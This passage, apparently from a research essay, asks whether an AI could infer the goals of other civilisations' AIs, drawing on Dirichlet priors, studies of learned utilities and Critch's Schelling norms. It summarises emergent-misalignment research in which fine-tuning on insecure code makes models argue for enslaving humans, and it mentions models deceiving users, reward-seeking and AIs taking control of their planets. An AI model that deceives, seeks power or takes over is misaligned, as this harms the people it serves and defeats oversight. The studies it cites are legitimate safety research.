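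A reasoner could try to avoid this theory by treating its own civilisation as a sample. Suppose there are ten types of value system and the reasoner does not know how common each is. It can express its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the ways of dividing a population among the types. In the symmetric version, every type has the same parameter *a* (unrelated to the *a* in the model of tails). If *a* is 1, every way of dividing the population is equally probable. If *a* is close to 0, one type probably has almost all the civilisations, and each type is equally likely to be that one.

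After the reasoner has observed its own civilisation, the probability that the next one has the same type is

(1 + *a*)/(1 + 10*a*).

This is 18 per cent if *a* is 1 and 92 per cent if *a* is 0.01. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much clustering the reasoner assumed at the start.

The observation doesn't correct that assumption, because under either prior the first civilisation had a 10 per cent chance of being of any given type. A second civilisation of the same type would favour *a* = 0.01 by about 5 to 1, and one of a different type would favour *a* = 1 by 10 to 1. An AI that will never observe a second civilisation can't make this comparison. It is worse off than origin-of-life researchers, who can at least learn something from how soon life appeared on Earth.

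The result also depends on how the reasoner divides up the types. If it splits each of the ten into ten subtypes and keeps *a* at 1 for every subtype, the chance that the next civilisation belongs to the same original type falls from 18 to 11 per cent, although nothing about the civilisations has changed. This is the same problem of choosing categories that made indifference unreliable.

Brewer and colleagues apply the same kind of prior to countries. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and does not know any country's population. With *a* = 1 for every country, she should think it 75 per cent likely that Wales has more people than the United States. Someone born in Monaco who used the same reasoning would be even more wrong. Brewer and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the method, because few people are born in Monaco and any method of learning from evidence will sometimes mislead an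 unlucky observer. But an AI cannot tell from its own case whether its makers are similarly unusual among civilisations.

People necessarily belong to a species capable of science, so their ability to cooperate is poor evidence about animals in general. This is not a problem for inferences about other civilisations, which must have had similar abilities. A more serious bias arises because populous civilisations contain more observers. Brewer and colleagues argue that observers should treat themselves as random individuals, not as members of a randomly chosen civilisation. Suppose one civilisation in ten produces a trillion people and the rest produce 10 billion each. About 92 per cent of all people then live in the populous civilisations. If some values, such as wanting many children, lead to large populations, observers will tend to overestimate how many civilisations have those values.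 The error may matter less for trade if populous civilisations also control more resources.

Even a reasoner that settled on a value for *a* would learn little about whom to trade with. If *a* is 0.01, it expects 92 per cent of civilisations to share its type of values, so it has little to gain from trade. If *a* is 1, it expects 82 per cent to have other values, but it gives each of the other nine types the same probability, about 9 per cent, and so has no reason to do a favour for one instead of another. To choose between them, it would need an argument that some values are more likely to evolve than others. The best such arguments concern care for relatives, reciprocity and other broad tendencies, from which a reasoner could not infer most of what a civilisation would ask a distant AI to do.

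## From a civilisation's values to the goals of its AIs

An AI that somehow knew what every civilisation values would still have to work out what their AIs want, because builders may fail to give an AI the goal they intended. Let *s* be the probability that they succeed, *V*(*g*) the share of civilisations whose values amount to goal *g*, and *F*(*g*) the probability that a failure produces *g*. The prior over AI goals is then a mixture:

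P(*g*) = *s* × *V*(*g*) + (1 − *s*) × *F*(*g*).

Suppose the values of 5 per cent of civilisations fall in one cluster. If builders give their AIs the goals they intend 80 per cent of the time, 4 per cent of all AIs have a goal in that cluster by design. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the figure is 0.5 per cent. Both rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

Accidental goals make up the rest. If they are scattered over a vast space, almost none of them land in the cluster, and its share stays at 4 or 0.5 per cent. But accidental goals might also cluster. If one failure in five led to the same goal, that goal would belong to 4 per cent of AIs at the higher success rate and 18 per cent at the lower one. At the lower rate, an AI looking for trading partners would learn more from studying how training goes wrong than how life evolves.

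Failures could also be near misses. In the earlier model of fragile values, a stranger who lacked one of the hundred components lost only 1 per cent under an AI that served them all. A stranger who lacks ten loses 10 per cent, which is still within the tolerance used to define a cluster. So if half of all failures merely leave out a few of the makers' concerns, the cluster's share at the lower success rate is 2.75 per cent instead of 0.5. Failures that add a new concern don't raise the share, because an AI aiming at the makers' values would neglect that concern completely.

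The formula assumes that every civilisation has the same chance of success, but patient and cautious ones might do better. If builders in the cluster succeeded 80 per cent of the time and all others 10 per cent, the cluster's 5 per cent of civilisations would produce about 30 per cent of the AIs that share their makers' values.

### How an AI gets a goal nobody chose

A post from Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues that builders can't simply write an AI's goal into its code. If the code for a paperclip-maximising AI scores what its cameras show, the AI will keep looking at paperclips, because it loses points whenever it looks away to make more. If the code scores the AI's internal picture of the world, the builders must know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips, and the code may stop working when the AI revises its concepts. The post therefore predicts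 that AIs will learn their goals from examples. An AI may generalise wrongly from these examples, and its goal may drift if it keeps learning after deployment.

According to the post, this argument is not a proof. But nothing in it is specific to humans, so it gives some reason to expect other civilisations' AIs to have learned goals too.

A learned goal depends on the training data, the objective that training rewards, and the algorithm that adjusts the AI. All three interacted in the video-game AI that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Going right and collecting the coin earned the same reward in its training data, and the algorithm happened to produce an AI that went right. If the designers had always put the coin at the top of a tower, the AI might have learned to climb.

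Other civilisations could well train their AIs with an algorithm similar to ours. Gradient descent requires little more than calculus, although they might prefer another method, such as simulated evolution. They might also choose broadly similar objectives, since any civilisation could find a use for an AI that makes good predictions or does what its makers approve of. But what the makers approve of depends on their values. The training data are likely to differ most. Two civilisations' records would contain the same physics and mathematics, but would describe people with different bodies, histories and stories.

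The accidental goals most likely to recur are therefore those that come from the training process rather than the data. For example, AIs in many civilisations might come to want the reward signal for its own sake. But this would be a poor basis for trade, because each AI would presumably want its own reward signal, which a distant AI cannot send.

Some failures may not produce a definite goal. An AI that searches hard for plans that score well on its learned goal will tend to find plans that score well only because of errors in what it learned. According to Conjecture's post, the likely result is incoherent behaviour fitted to those errors, rather than competent pursuit of an alien goal. A distant benefactor could do little for such an AI. The post also argues for being fairly optimistic about success, because an AI's goal should generalise about as well as its other abilities if it learns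 both in the same way, and because builders control training far more closely than evolution controlled the making of humans.

### Whether more capable models want the same things

Language models are the best available evidence about what trained AIs come to prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 18 models whose parameters anyone can download and 5 proprietary ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

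From the answers they estimated an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ* for every event. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

These utilities fitted the answers of large models better than those of small ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, also had more similar utilities. Most of the models had similar political preferences on a separate list of 150 proposals for American policy. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that training on overlapping data caused the similarity.

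Some of the preferences look accidental. By one calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably never intended. If other models acquired the same accidental preferences, this would suggest that when developers fail to give AIs the goals they intended, the AIs tend to end up with similar goals.

The growing similarity between models' utilities may partly reflect less noise in the measurements. If two models have identical preferences but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise, the measurements will correlate at 0.5. If only 10 per cent is noise, they will correlate at 0.9. Mazeika and colleagues found that weaker models give less decisive answers, so their utilities could look less alike even if their preferences were just as similar. Some of the events also leave little room for disagreement, since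 any model that understands the question should rank an asteroid disaster below receiving a kayak.

Other researchers doubt that such answers measure values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested surveys meant to reveal models' cultural values and warned that the results may depend on the survey's design. *Utility Engineering* includes some checks against this. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or relabelled the options. Models sometimes chose option A whichever event it stood for, but Mazeika and colleagues argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Counting such answers as ties made the utilities fit better.

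Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 events from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed if its chance of choosing the event never fell as the event improved.

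On average, 16 model configurations passed only 59.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, since they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time in direct comparisons. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 per cent. Reasoning improved the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's.

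The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall, so the models seem to have rough preferences without an exact ranking. They were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts. If so, the models' preferences are least definite on the questions where a distant benefactor would most need guidance.

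A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten leading models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found that the choices of every pair correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, regardless of where the models came from. But the values the models reported in a questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values in their choices, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap between measured utilities and behaviour.

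*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), however, inferred priorities from clinical decisions and found no evidence that models were less diverse than physicians. Models may share broad values but weigh them differently in a particular field, much as human societies can approve of the same seven kinds of cooperation but rank them differently. So even if AIs strongly tend to share broad values, a trading partner might still not know which trade-offs to make.

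The agreement that exists among AIs seems to come from both human texts and human approval. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which studied repetitive output rather than values, found that the tendency was already present before developers trained the models to follow instructions, and that this training strengthened it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models resemble a single value profile at the edge of the human range, and attributed this to signals that amplify the values people describe most favourably. A civilisation with different texts and different ideas of what deserves approval could produce AIs that agree just as closely on different values.

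### Traits that come in bundles

Accidental goals could also cluster because an AI's traits occur in groups. If an AI can have or lack each of ten traits independently, there are 1,024 possible characters, but there are only two if the ten traits always occur together.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported evidence of bundling in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for enslaving humans. This is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 per cent of those to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same kind of code as material for a security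 course, so the model seemed to be responding to what the code implied about its author.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity they called a toxic persona. Strengthening this pattern made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training on 200 good examples was enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

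These results fit the theory, summarised in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training texts and that later training selects among them. On this theory, insecure code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so training on it favours such characters. The paper proposes that training may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

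Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the source of these characters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They trained four open models on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. Afterwards, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on good examples. They searched a million web pages for text that activated the relevant patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. The models' real training data are secret, so the pages came from a substitute collection. Training on the stories themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Human stories may thus supply the character even if training on them is not enough to make a model adopt it.

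Nadaf found a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the block also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, which weakens this evidence. Betley's comparison also did not replicate in this model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the version framed as teaching material.

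The effect may also be less uniform than its name suggests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it was sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. So there are probably several bundles, or one whose contents vary with the training.

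Even if there are several bundles, there are far fewer of them than possible combinations of traits, so AIs trained on human texts might fail in a limited number of ways. AIs trained on another civilisation's texts would learn that civilisation's characters. Some of these might resemble characters in human stories. If cooperation poses similar problems for social animals everywhere, many civilisations probably tell stories about cheats and tyrants.

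An AI with a tyrant's character would be hard to trade with, however. Vetter and colleagues report that most of the patterns that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control. A distant AI can't provide power, just as it can't provide survival. To do the tyrant a favour, the distant AI would need to know what the tyrant wants power for, and the studies of emergent misalignment don't address that.

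### Many models from one civilisation

Besides having similar capabilities, language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, and their developers use similar methods and read each other's papers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems and concluded that their similar internal representations reflect the structure of language, not a shared way of reasoning about the world. Models can also come to agree on tasks where values hardly matter. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), Nakayashiki and Watanabe had models choose which passages of web pages to highlight. On their measure of agreement, two models from 2024 scored 0.056, two from 2026 scored 0.178, and human readers scored about 0.041 with each other.

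A formula from survey statistics shows how much this common origin matters. Let *ρ* be the fraction of all variation in AI goals that lies between civilisations instead of between AIs of the same civilisation. For estimating the average goal of all AIs, *n* AIs from one civilisation are then worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 23 models in *Utility Engineering* are worth about seven independent AIs. If *ρ* is 0.9, they are worth 1.1.

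Nobody can estimate *ρ* from a single civilisation. The models might agree because capable AIs everywhere develop similar goals, or because they all learned from humans. Both explanations predict the observed agreement, so it gives little reason to favour either. Training models on separate bodies of human text would be a better test, because if they still agreed, overlapping data would be a less likely cause. But humans would still have written all the texts and decided which answers to reward.

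## Whether reasoning or coordination would bring goals together

AIs that start with different goals might still end up with similar ones. They might all discover the same moral truths and act on them, or they might settle on a common standard because each wants to agree with the others. If either happened reliably, an AI could learn something about the goals of unseen AIs by reasoning alone, however little it knew about their makers.

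### Moral truth as a common goal

The argument that moral truth would unite AIs has three premises.

1. There are moral truths that hold for every agent, whatever it happens to want.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any such agent that discovers them will act on them.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The first premise is moral realism, and the other two are strong forms of moral cognitivism and moral internalism. The paper notes that philosophers dispute all three.

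The first premise could be true without the others. Moral truths might exist but be impossible to discover by reasoning. Or an AI might understand that torture is wrong but have little or no motivation to avoid it.

Philosophers have not yet agreed on an ethical theory. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent described themselves as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, 44.1 per cent favoured an ethics of duties or of virtues, and 32.3 per cent chose "other". This is only weak evidence against the second premise, because a superintelligence might resolve questions that philosophers have not. But the disagreement means that nobody can yet use the argument to predict what goals AIs will have.

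Even if all three premises are true, AIs would share a goal only if morality gave everyone the same aim. If morality required each agent to look after its own makers, AIs with different makers would agree about ethics but have different goals.

If morality does give everyone the same aim, each AI could learn the goals of all the others by working out what it ought to want itself. This would be a universally derivable prior in the strongest sense, but it would leave almost nothing to trade. Oesterheld pointed out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents with the same values need to cooperate only to coordinate their efforts. For example, if they all wanted every possible symphony to exist somewhere, they would do better to start with different ones.

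There would be more to trade if the third premise held for only some AIs. Suppose every AI can discover the moral truth but only one in ten cares about it. The other nine would know exactly what the tenth wanted without wanting it themselves. Moral AIs would then form a cluster that is specific, not universal, and discoverable by reasoning, much as the 2012 objector required. But reasoning alone would not reveal the cluster's size, which would depend on how civilisations build their AIs. The first two premises would still have to be true.

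### The orthogonality thesis

The main opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012 and Stuart Armstrong defended in 2013. It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates it to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. On this view, an AI uses its intelligence to achieve its goals and never concludes from reasoning alone that they are pointless.

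*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which almost any pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version. The literature review mentions that if other agents respond to what an AI wants, the AI may gain by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts.

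Both versions are about which minds are possible. Like the space of goals, they don't establish which minds exist, so neither gives a prior. The thesis implies only that a reasoner can't infer an AI's goal from its intelligence.

Oesterheld makes a similar claim about decision theory, in reply to the idea that agents clever enough to cooperate acausally would also be clever enough to find the correct morality. He uses a larger version of the dilemma between two copies. Each of 20 people who think alike can either give every other participant $2 or take $5. Each receives $38 if all give and $5 if all take, so by the same reasoning as before they should give.

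Oesterheld then imagines that the participants are sadists and the prizes are hours of torturing a slave. If each dollar becomes an hour, mutual giving produces 760 hours of torture and mutual taking produces 100. The reasoning that led ordinary people to cooperate now leads the sadists to cause more suffering, so it helps agents achieve their goals without improving those goals.

A moral realist could reply that the sadists have reasoned well about how to get more torture but haven't asked whether torture is worth having. Oesterheld considers a "moral decision theory" that would take this into account, but says that sadists would have no reason to adopt it, given what they want. This assumes that an agent's reasons depend on its goals, which is roughly what the realist denies. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* acknowledges a similar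 circularity in its own argument, which relies on the idea that an AI can have stable final goals, even though that idea belongs to the theory that the Tall Order would undermine.

Oesterheld also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that decision theory should consider more than what an action causes, yet their values differ significantly. Two people are a very small sample, but they show that accepting this kind of decision theory does not quickly lead humans to the same values. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision theories may be correlated in practice, but he doubts that the correlation is strong enough to leave little room for cooperation.

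A more recent objection, made in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that intelligence and values can't be completely separate, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic.

This may be true of animals without contradicting the orthogonality thesis, which allows for minds that evolution would never produce. It is also better evidence about the makers of AIs than about the AIs, which need not be products of evolution. And if every organism values its own survival and flourishing, their goals still differ because each wants this for itself, like the two AIs in the earlier example that each want to survive.

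### Whether good is a natural abstraction

Some researchers think current AIs are starting to converge on moral truth, or something like it. One is davidad, who directs a research programme on safe AI at the British agency ARIA. He explained his view in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), a conversation with a colleague who writes as Vals.

In 2012 davidad was not worried about AI, because he expected minds to be drawn towards a particular set of values as they became more sophisticated. He became less confident after AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. He still regards its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, as proof that an AI can be good at strategy without any morality. Language models have restored much of his confidence. They learn from human writing before they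 learn to pursue goals, and he thinks this has put them "in the right basin".

A basin is the set of starting points from which a process leads to the same end, just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. In davidad's view, the models are not yet at the bottom but will probably get there by reflecting on their values and improving themselves. He still sees a 5 to 8 per cent risk, which he considers unacceptable.

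He does not claim that every intelligent AI would become good. Specifying a starting point in the basin might take gigabits of information, so a prior based on description length would give these starting points almost no probability. He thinks that human texts contain enough of this information, and that it would be almost impossible to reach the basin by training from scratch on rewards alone. His view is therefore partly about how people make AIs, and it would apply to other civilisations only if their AIs learned from a similar record and that record led to the same basin.

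He expects that it would, and that minds that developed independently would agree on the value of compassion, relieving suffering and not coercing others. He does not expect them all to accept "one human, one vote" or to see cosmic value in the incense offerings of Buddhist ritual.

In a separate *Dialogue* (2026), davidad and Gabriel Alfour debated whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a concept that very different minds would all discover because it reflects something real. Temperature is a plausible example from physics. According to davidad, language models grasped such a concept sometime between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour thought that neither humans nor language models had found one.

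They compared morality to computing integrals, which mathematicians use to find areas and volumes. The basic idea is simple, but the calculations take many different tricks, and davidad would expect aliens to have mostly the same ones. Alfour replied that if morality were like this, we would have a standard definition of it and whole classes of moral problems with known solutions. In response, davidad suggested that humanity has solved some problems, and cited rights to life and property, the rule of law and progress in animal welfare. People could also calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined integrals. Alfour objected that even rights to life and property have so many exceptions that we clearly don't understand them.

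The two also disagreed about abortion. In davidad's view, abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once the foetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour was unhappy with the first claim and doubted that survival outside the womb makes such a fundamental difference. The 2012 objector had listed the moral status of unborn children among the things humans care about but disagree on. If there is a natural abstraction of good, it had not yet led two people from similar intellectual backgrounds to agree on this question.

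The evidence that language models have found the concept is also hard to assess. By his own account, davidad regained his confidence by talking to the models about it, and he accepts that this will make some people suspicious. Alfour argued that long conversations with a model change how a person judges its answers. Both agreed that models still often deceive their users, which davidad attributed to training that rewards cheating and instructions that put the models in an adversarial situation. But one commenter noted that a model may know what good means and not care, which would make the third premise of the moral realist argument false for that model.

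Even a model that cared about doing good would be weak evidence about aliens, because it might have learned its concept of good from human texts.

davidad expects aliens to agree because of how he thinks minds form coalitions, rather than because of an ordinary argument for moral truth. He thinks that minds throughout the multiverse choose which worlds to simulate, and that the ethical ways of living are those favoured by the largest coalition of these minds. From this he infers that the good must be fairly easy to work out, or the coalition could not form without communication. It must benefit all the members, because no member can invade a place it cannot reach. It must also value diversity, because simulating another world is worthwhile only if it produces something the simulators could not have specified in advance, such as forms of art they would never have imagined with their own senses.

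A commenter called this theory a promissory note. The definition of the largest coalition may not be robust, and the coalition's values may be incompatible with human flourishing in the near future. The theory also depends on a controversial view of which worlds exist and how much each counts.

### Matching answers without communicating

According to davidad, his views on these questions are closest to those of the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch asked which moral verdicts agents would give if they were all trying to give the same one.

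The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points. Suppose you have to meet someone in Paris tomorrow, but you haven't agreed on a time or place, and you both know you can't contact each other. You will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. You can choose the tower without liking it, as long as you expect the other person to go there and to expect you to do the same.

Critch argues that coordination becomes easier when more people take part. Suppose 40 per cent of people would choose the Eiffel Tower and 30 per cent the cathedral of Notre-Dame, with the rest scattered across the city. Someone who goes to the tower to meet one randomly chosen person has only a 40 per cent chance of success. In a group of 100, the tower will attract more people than the cathedral about 87 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,000 it almost always will. People who would not have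 crossed the city for a 40 per cent chance of success may do so if they are confident of joining the largest group. Their participation makes others more confident, so even more take part. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect.

He then defines the Schelling version of a question. Let *P* be a population and *Q* a multiple-choice question. *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the question of which answer to *Q* would be most common if every member of *P* answered separately and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

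The Schelling version of a question can have a clear answer when the original does not. If someone asks whether Asia is big, you might wonder what they are comparing it with, but if you have to match the answers of a large group of people, you will say yes.

The answer people give when trying to match each other may also differ from what they do. Critch has known communities where everyone trying to give the same answer as the others would have said that premarital sex was bad, although most members were having it. He therefore distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it and from following it.

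The cosmic version of a question, *C*(*Q*), is *S*(*G*, *Q*), where *G* includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. These civilisations have no shared history or famous landmarks. They share only what any successful civilisation would know, such as what helps civilisations survive and grow. To find a focal point, they need a simple reason to prefer one answer, and most of them must notice that reason.

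Critch looks for such reasons by asking whether a norm or its opposite is more adaptive at every scale. A norm passes this test if it helps individuals in a group flourish together, and does the same for groups in a society and societies in a larger union. Such norms tend to produce large civilisations, whose members make up more of *G*. He asks only whether something is good or bad when all else is equal. If lying is bad in this sense, then the fact that a plan involves lying counts against the plan, but the lying may still be justified.

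### Is stealing bad?

Critch's main example is stealing. He defines it as taking resources across another agent's boundary without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The other agent must be capable of coordinating with the thief. The definition excludes stable forms of predation and parasitism, because everyone involved can anticipate them.

Most civilisations probably develop some norm against stealing, because stealing makes it harder to plan. Anything with plans and an internal structure needs some of that structure to stay in place. A cell dies if its chemical processes interfere with one another too much, and a computer may crash if one program writes over the memory of another.

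Next, Critch considers the opposite norm, that stealing is good. Every part of a civilisation would then have to use resources to guard its supplies against every other part. He can imagine exceptions, such as a civilisation so communal that its parts make no plans of their own, but he thinks these are contrived or change the meaning of "stealing".

The case against stealing is therefore simpler than the case for it. Agents trying to match each other's answers will notice this, expect others to notice it too, and answer "bad". Each agent's expectation strengthens the others', as in Paris. Critch argues similarly that trade is good if it helps each party to survive, grow or reproduce.

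He admits that simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10 per cent of the population thinks something is good for a simple reason, 20 per cent thinks it is bad for a simple reason, and 70 per cent thinks it is good for a reason too difficult for humans to understand. Humans would see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", even though 80 per cent thinks it is good. More advanced civilisations may know many arguments that we don't.

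The easiest questions to answer are also the most general. Critch is much less sure whether it is good to punish a man for loving another man, because the answer depends on sex, gender and other features of human biology. Intelligent beings elsewhere may have nothing like them. A reasoner could therefore be most confident about verdicts that contain the least information about any particular civilisation.

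### Objections to the cosmic verdict

The participation effect helps a reasoner on Earth less than the Paris example suggests. A large group removes the uncertainty that comes from picking people at random, but it doesn't help someone who is mistaken about the population. One commenter, a longtime Parisian, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, then asked Google's Gemini and got the Eiffel Tower in English but the square in French. A larger group of tourists would not show where Parisians meet. An AI that has never observed another civilisation is mostly uncertain about the population itself.

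Another commenter thought that Critch had combined the question of whether it is good to steal from members of one's own civilisation with the question of whether it is good to steal from outsiders. A civilisation that plunders its neighbours might answer no to the first and yes to the second. If respondents answered the questions separately, they might converge on those two answers.

Critch replied that stealing between groups is just stealing at a larger scale, since groups can belong to a larger society that benefits from trade and suffers from conflict. He conceded that respondents, if they had to choose, might agree that it is better to steal from outsiders than from insiders. The commenter answered that scale matters because laws are harder to enforce between nations than between neighbours. Critch's reply is therefore more convincing for civilisations that already belong to a larger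 society than for isolated ones.

The commenter also suspected that Critch had given too little weight to singletons, single agents that have taken over their planets and so have nobody there to steal from. Critch's argument treats civilisations without separate parts as edge cases. That may be reasonable for evolved creatures, but it is less obviously so for AIs, since one AI might take control of everything its makers had. If resources determine an agent's weight in the population, singletons might even be typical.

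Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected that the question itself may be parochial. When he programs with AI agents, he constantly shuts some of them down and takes back their computing resources. He imagined a civilisation made up entirely of agents aligned to one superintelligence. Its members might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes time, or might never see it as a moral issue. In his view, the norm against stealing depends on people having conflicting values that they can't remove and being unable to create new agents to make full use of stolen resources.

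Critch replied by questioning whether these were cases of stealing. If a controller steps in after more than half of the small pieces of text an agent produces, it may be more accurate to regard the controller and the agent as one system. He also said he had started from his work on a mathematical description of the boundaries between agents and their environments, not from a human moral concern. "Stealing" was the closest ordinary word for taking something across a boundary.

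Dai still doubted that beings elsewhere would be trying to agree on this particular question. Critch answered that they don't have to be, because he is asking only what they would say if they were. This answers the objection but makes the conclusion less useful for a prior, because we could know how distant agents would answer a hypothetical question without knowing how they live. Critch allows that a norm can be the cosmic Schelling answer even if most of the population doesn't follow it.

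The answer also depends on the assumed cosmic population. Critch suggests starting with some distribution *D* over possible minds, asking what distribution each mind in *D* would choose, and averaging their choices to get a new distribution. Repeating this might produce a compromise that depends little on the starting distribution. He thinks "stealing is bad" would more likely than not remain after every step.

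A commenter worried that the process would instead lead to solipsists, agents who think the population consists only of themselves. Suppose there are two types of mind. Type A thinks half of all minds are A and half are B, while type B thinks all are B. A's share halves with each round of averaging, so if it starts with 80 per cent of the population, it has 40 per cent after one round, 20 per cent after two and 10 per cent after three. B eventually takes over even if it starts out very rare.

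Critch replied that solipsism is not adaptive, because civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and are useful. That is a good reason to expect type B to be rare at the start, but in this example rarity only delays its takeover. Critch would need to exclude type B from the averaging, perhaps because its distribution is not general enough to count as cosmic. Someone would then have to decide which distributions are general enough, and agents might disagree about that too.

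One commenter argued that if respondents were asked whether agents should follow their own morality or the cosmic Schelling answer, they would converge on the Schelling answer that agents should follow their own morality, because the argument for it is simpler. Critch said this sounded reasonable. He regards cosmic norms as one consideration among many, not as a replacement for an agent's other values.

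### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Critch had earlier applied similar reasoning directly to acausal trade. He argued that a civilisation should ask what distant civilisations in general would find agreeable, instead of looking for individual partners. He calls the resulting norms acausal normalcy, because he expects many of them to resemble ordinary human ones. He thinks the most likely candidates concern respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. "Ask before you enter my home" is a better candidate than "follow this season's fashions", because living things need boundaries to exist. On a larger scale, such a norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

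Acausal normalcy also responds to the 2012 objection that an AI would have to simulate another AI that was simulating it. Critch argues that agents can reason about each other using proofs instead. Let *x* be the statement that every agent follows a certain norm. Suppose each agent follows the norm if it can prove that "if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true".

Suppose there is a proof of *x*. Anyone could turn it into a proof of the conditional, because an if-then statement is true whenever its second part is true. Each agent would then follow the norm, so *x* would be true. This reasoning shows that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true, so it is itself a proof of the conditional. The agents can find this proof, so they all follow the norm. This result is Payor's lemma.

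The proof avoids an endless series of simulations, but it assumes that every agent has the same rule and can rely on the others having it. It also works for any norm. If *x* meant that every agent makes paperclips, the same steps would lead them all to make paperclips. So the agents need another reason to choose respect for boundaries, and the reason Critch gives is that boundaries are useful to living things. He doesn't think the norms are compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically.

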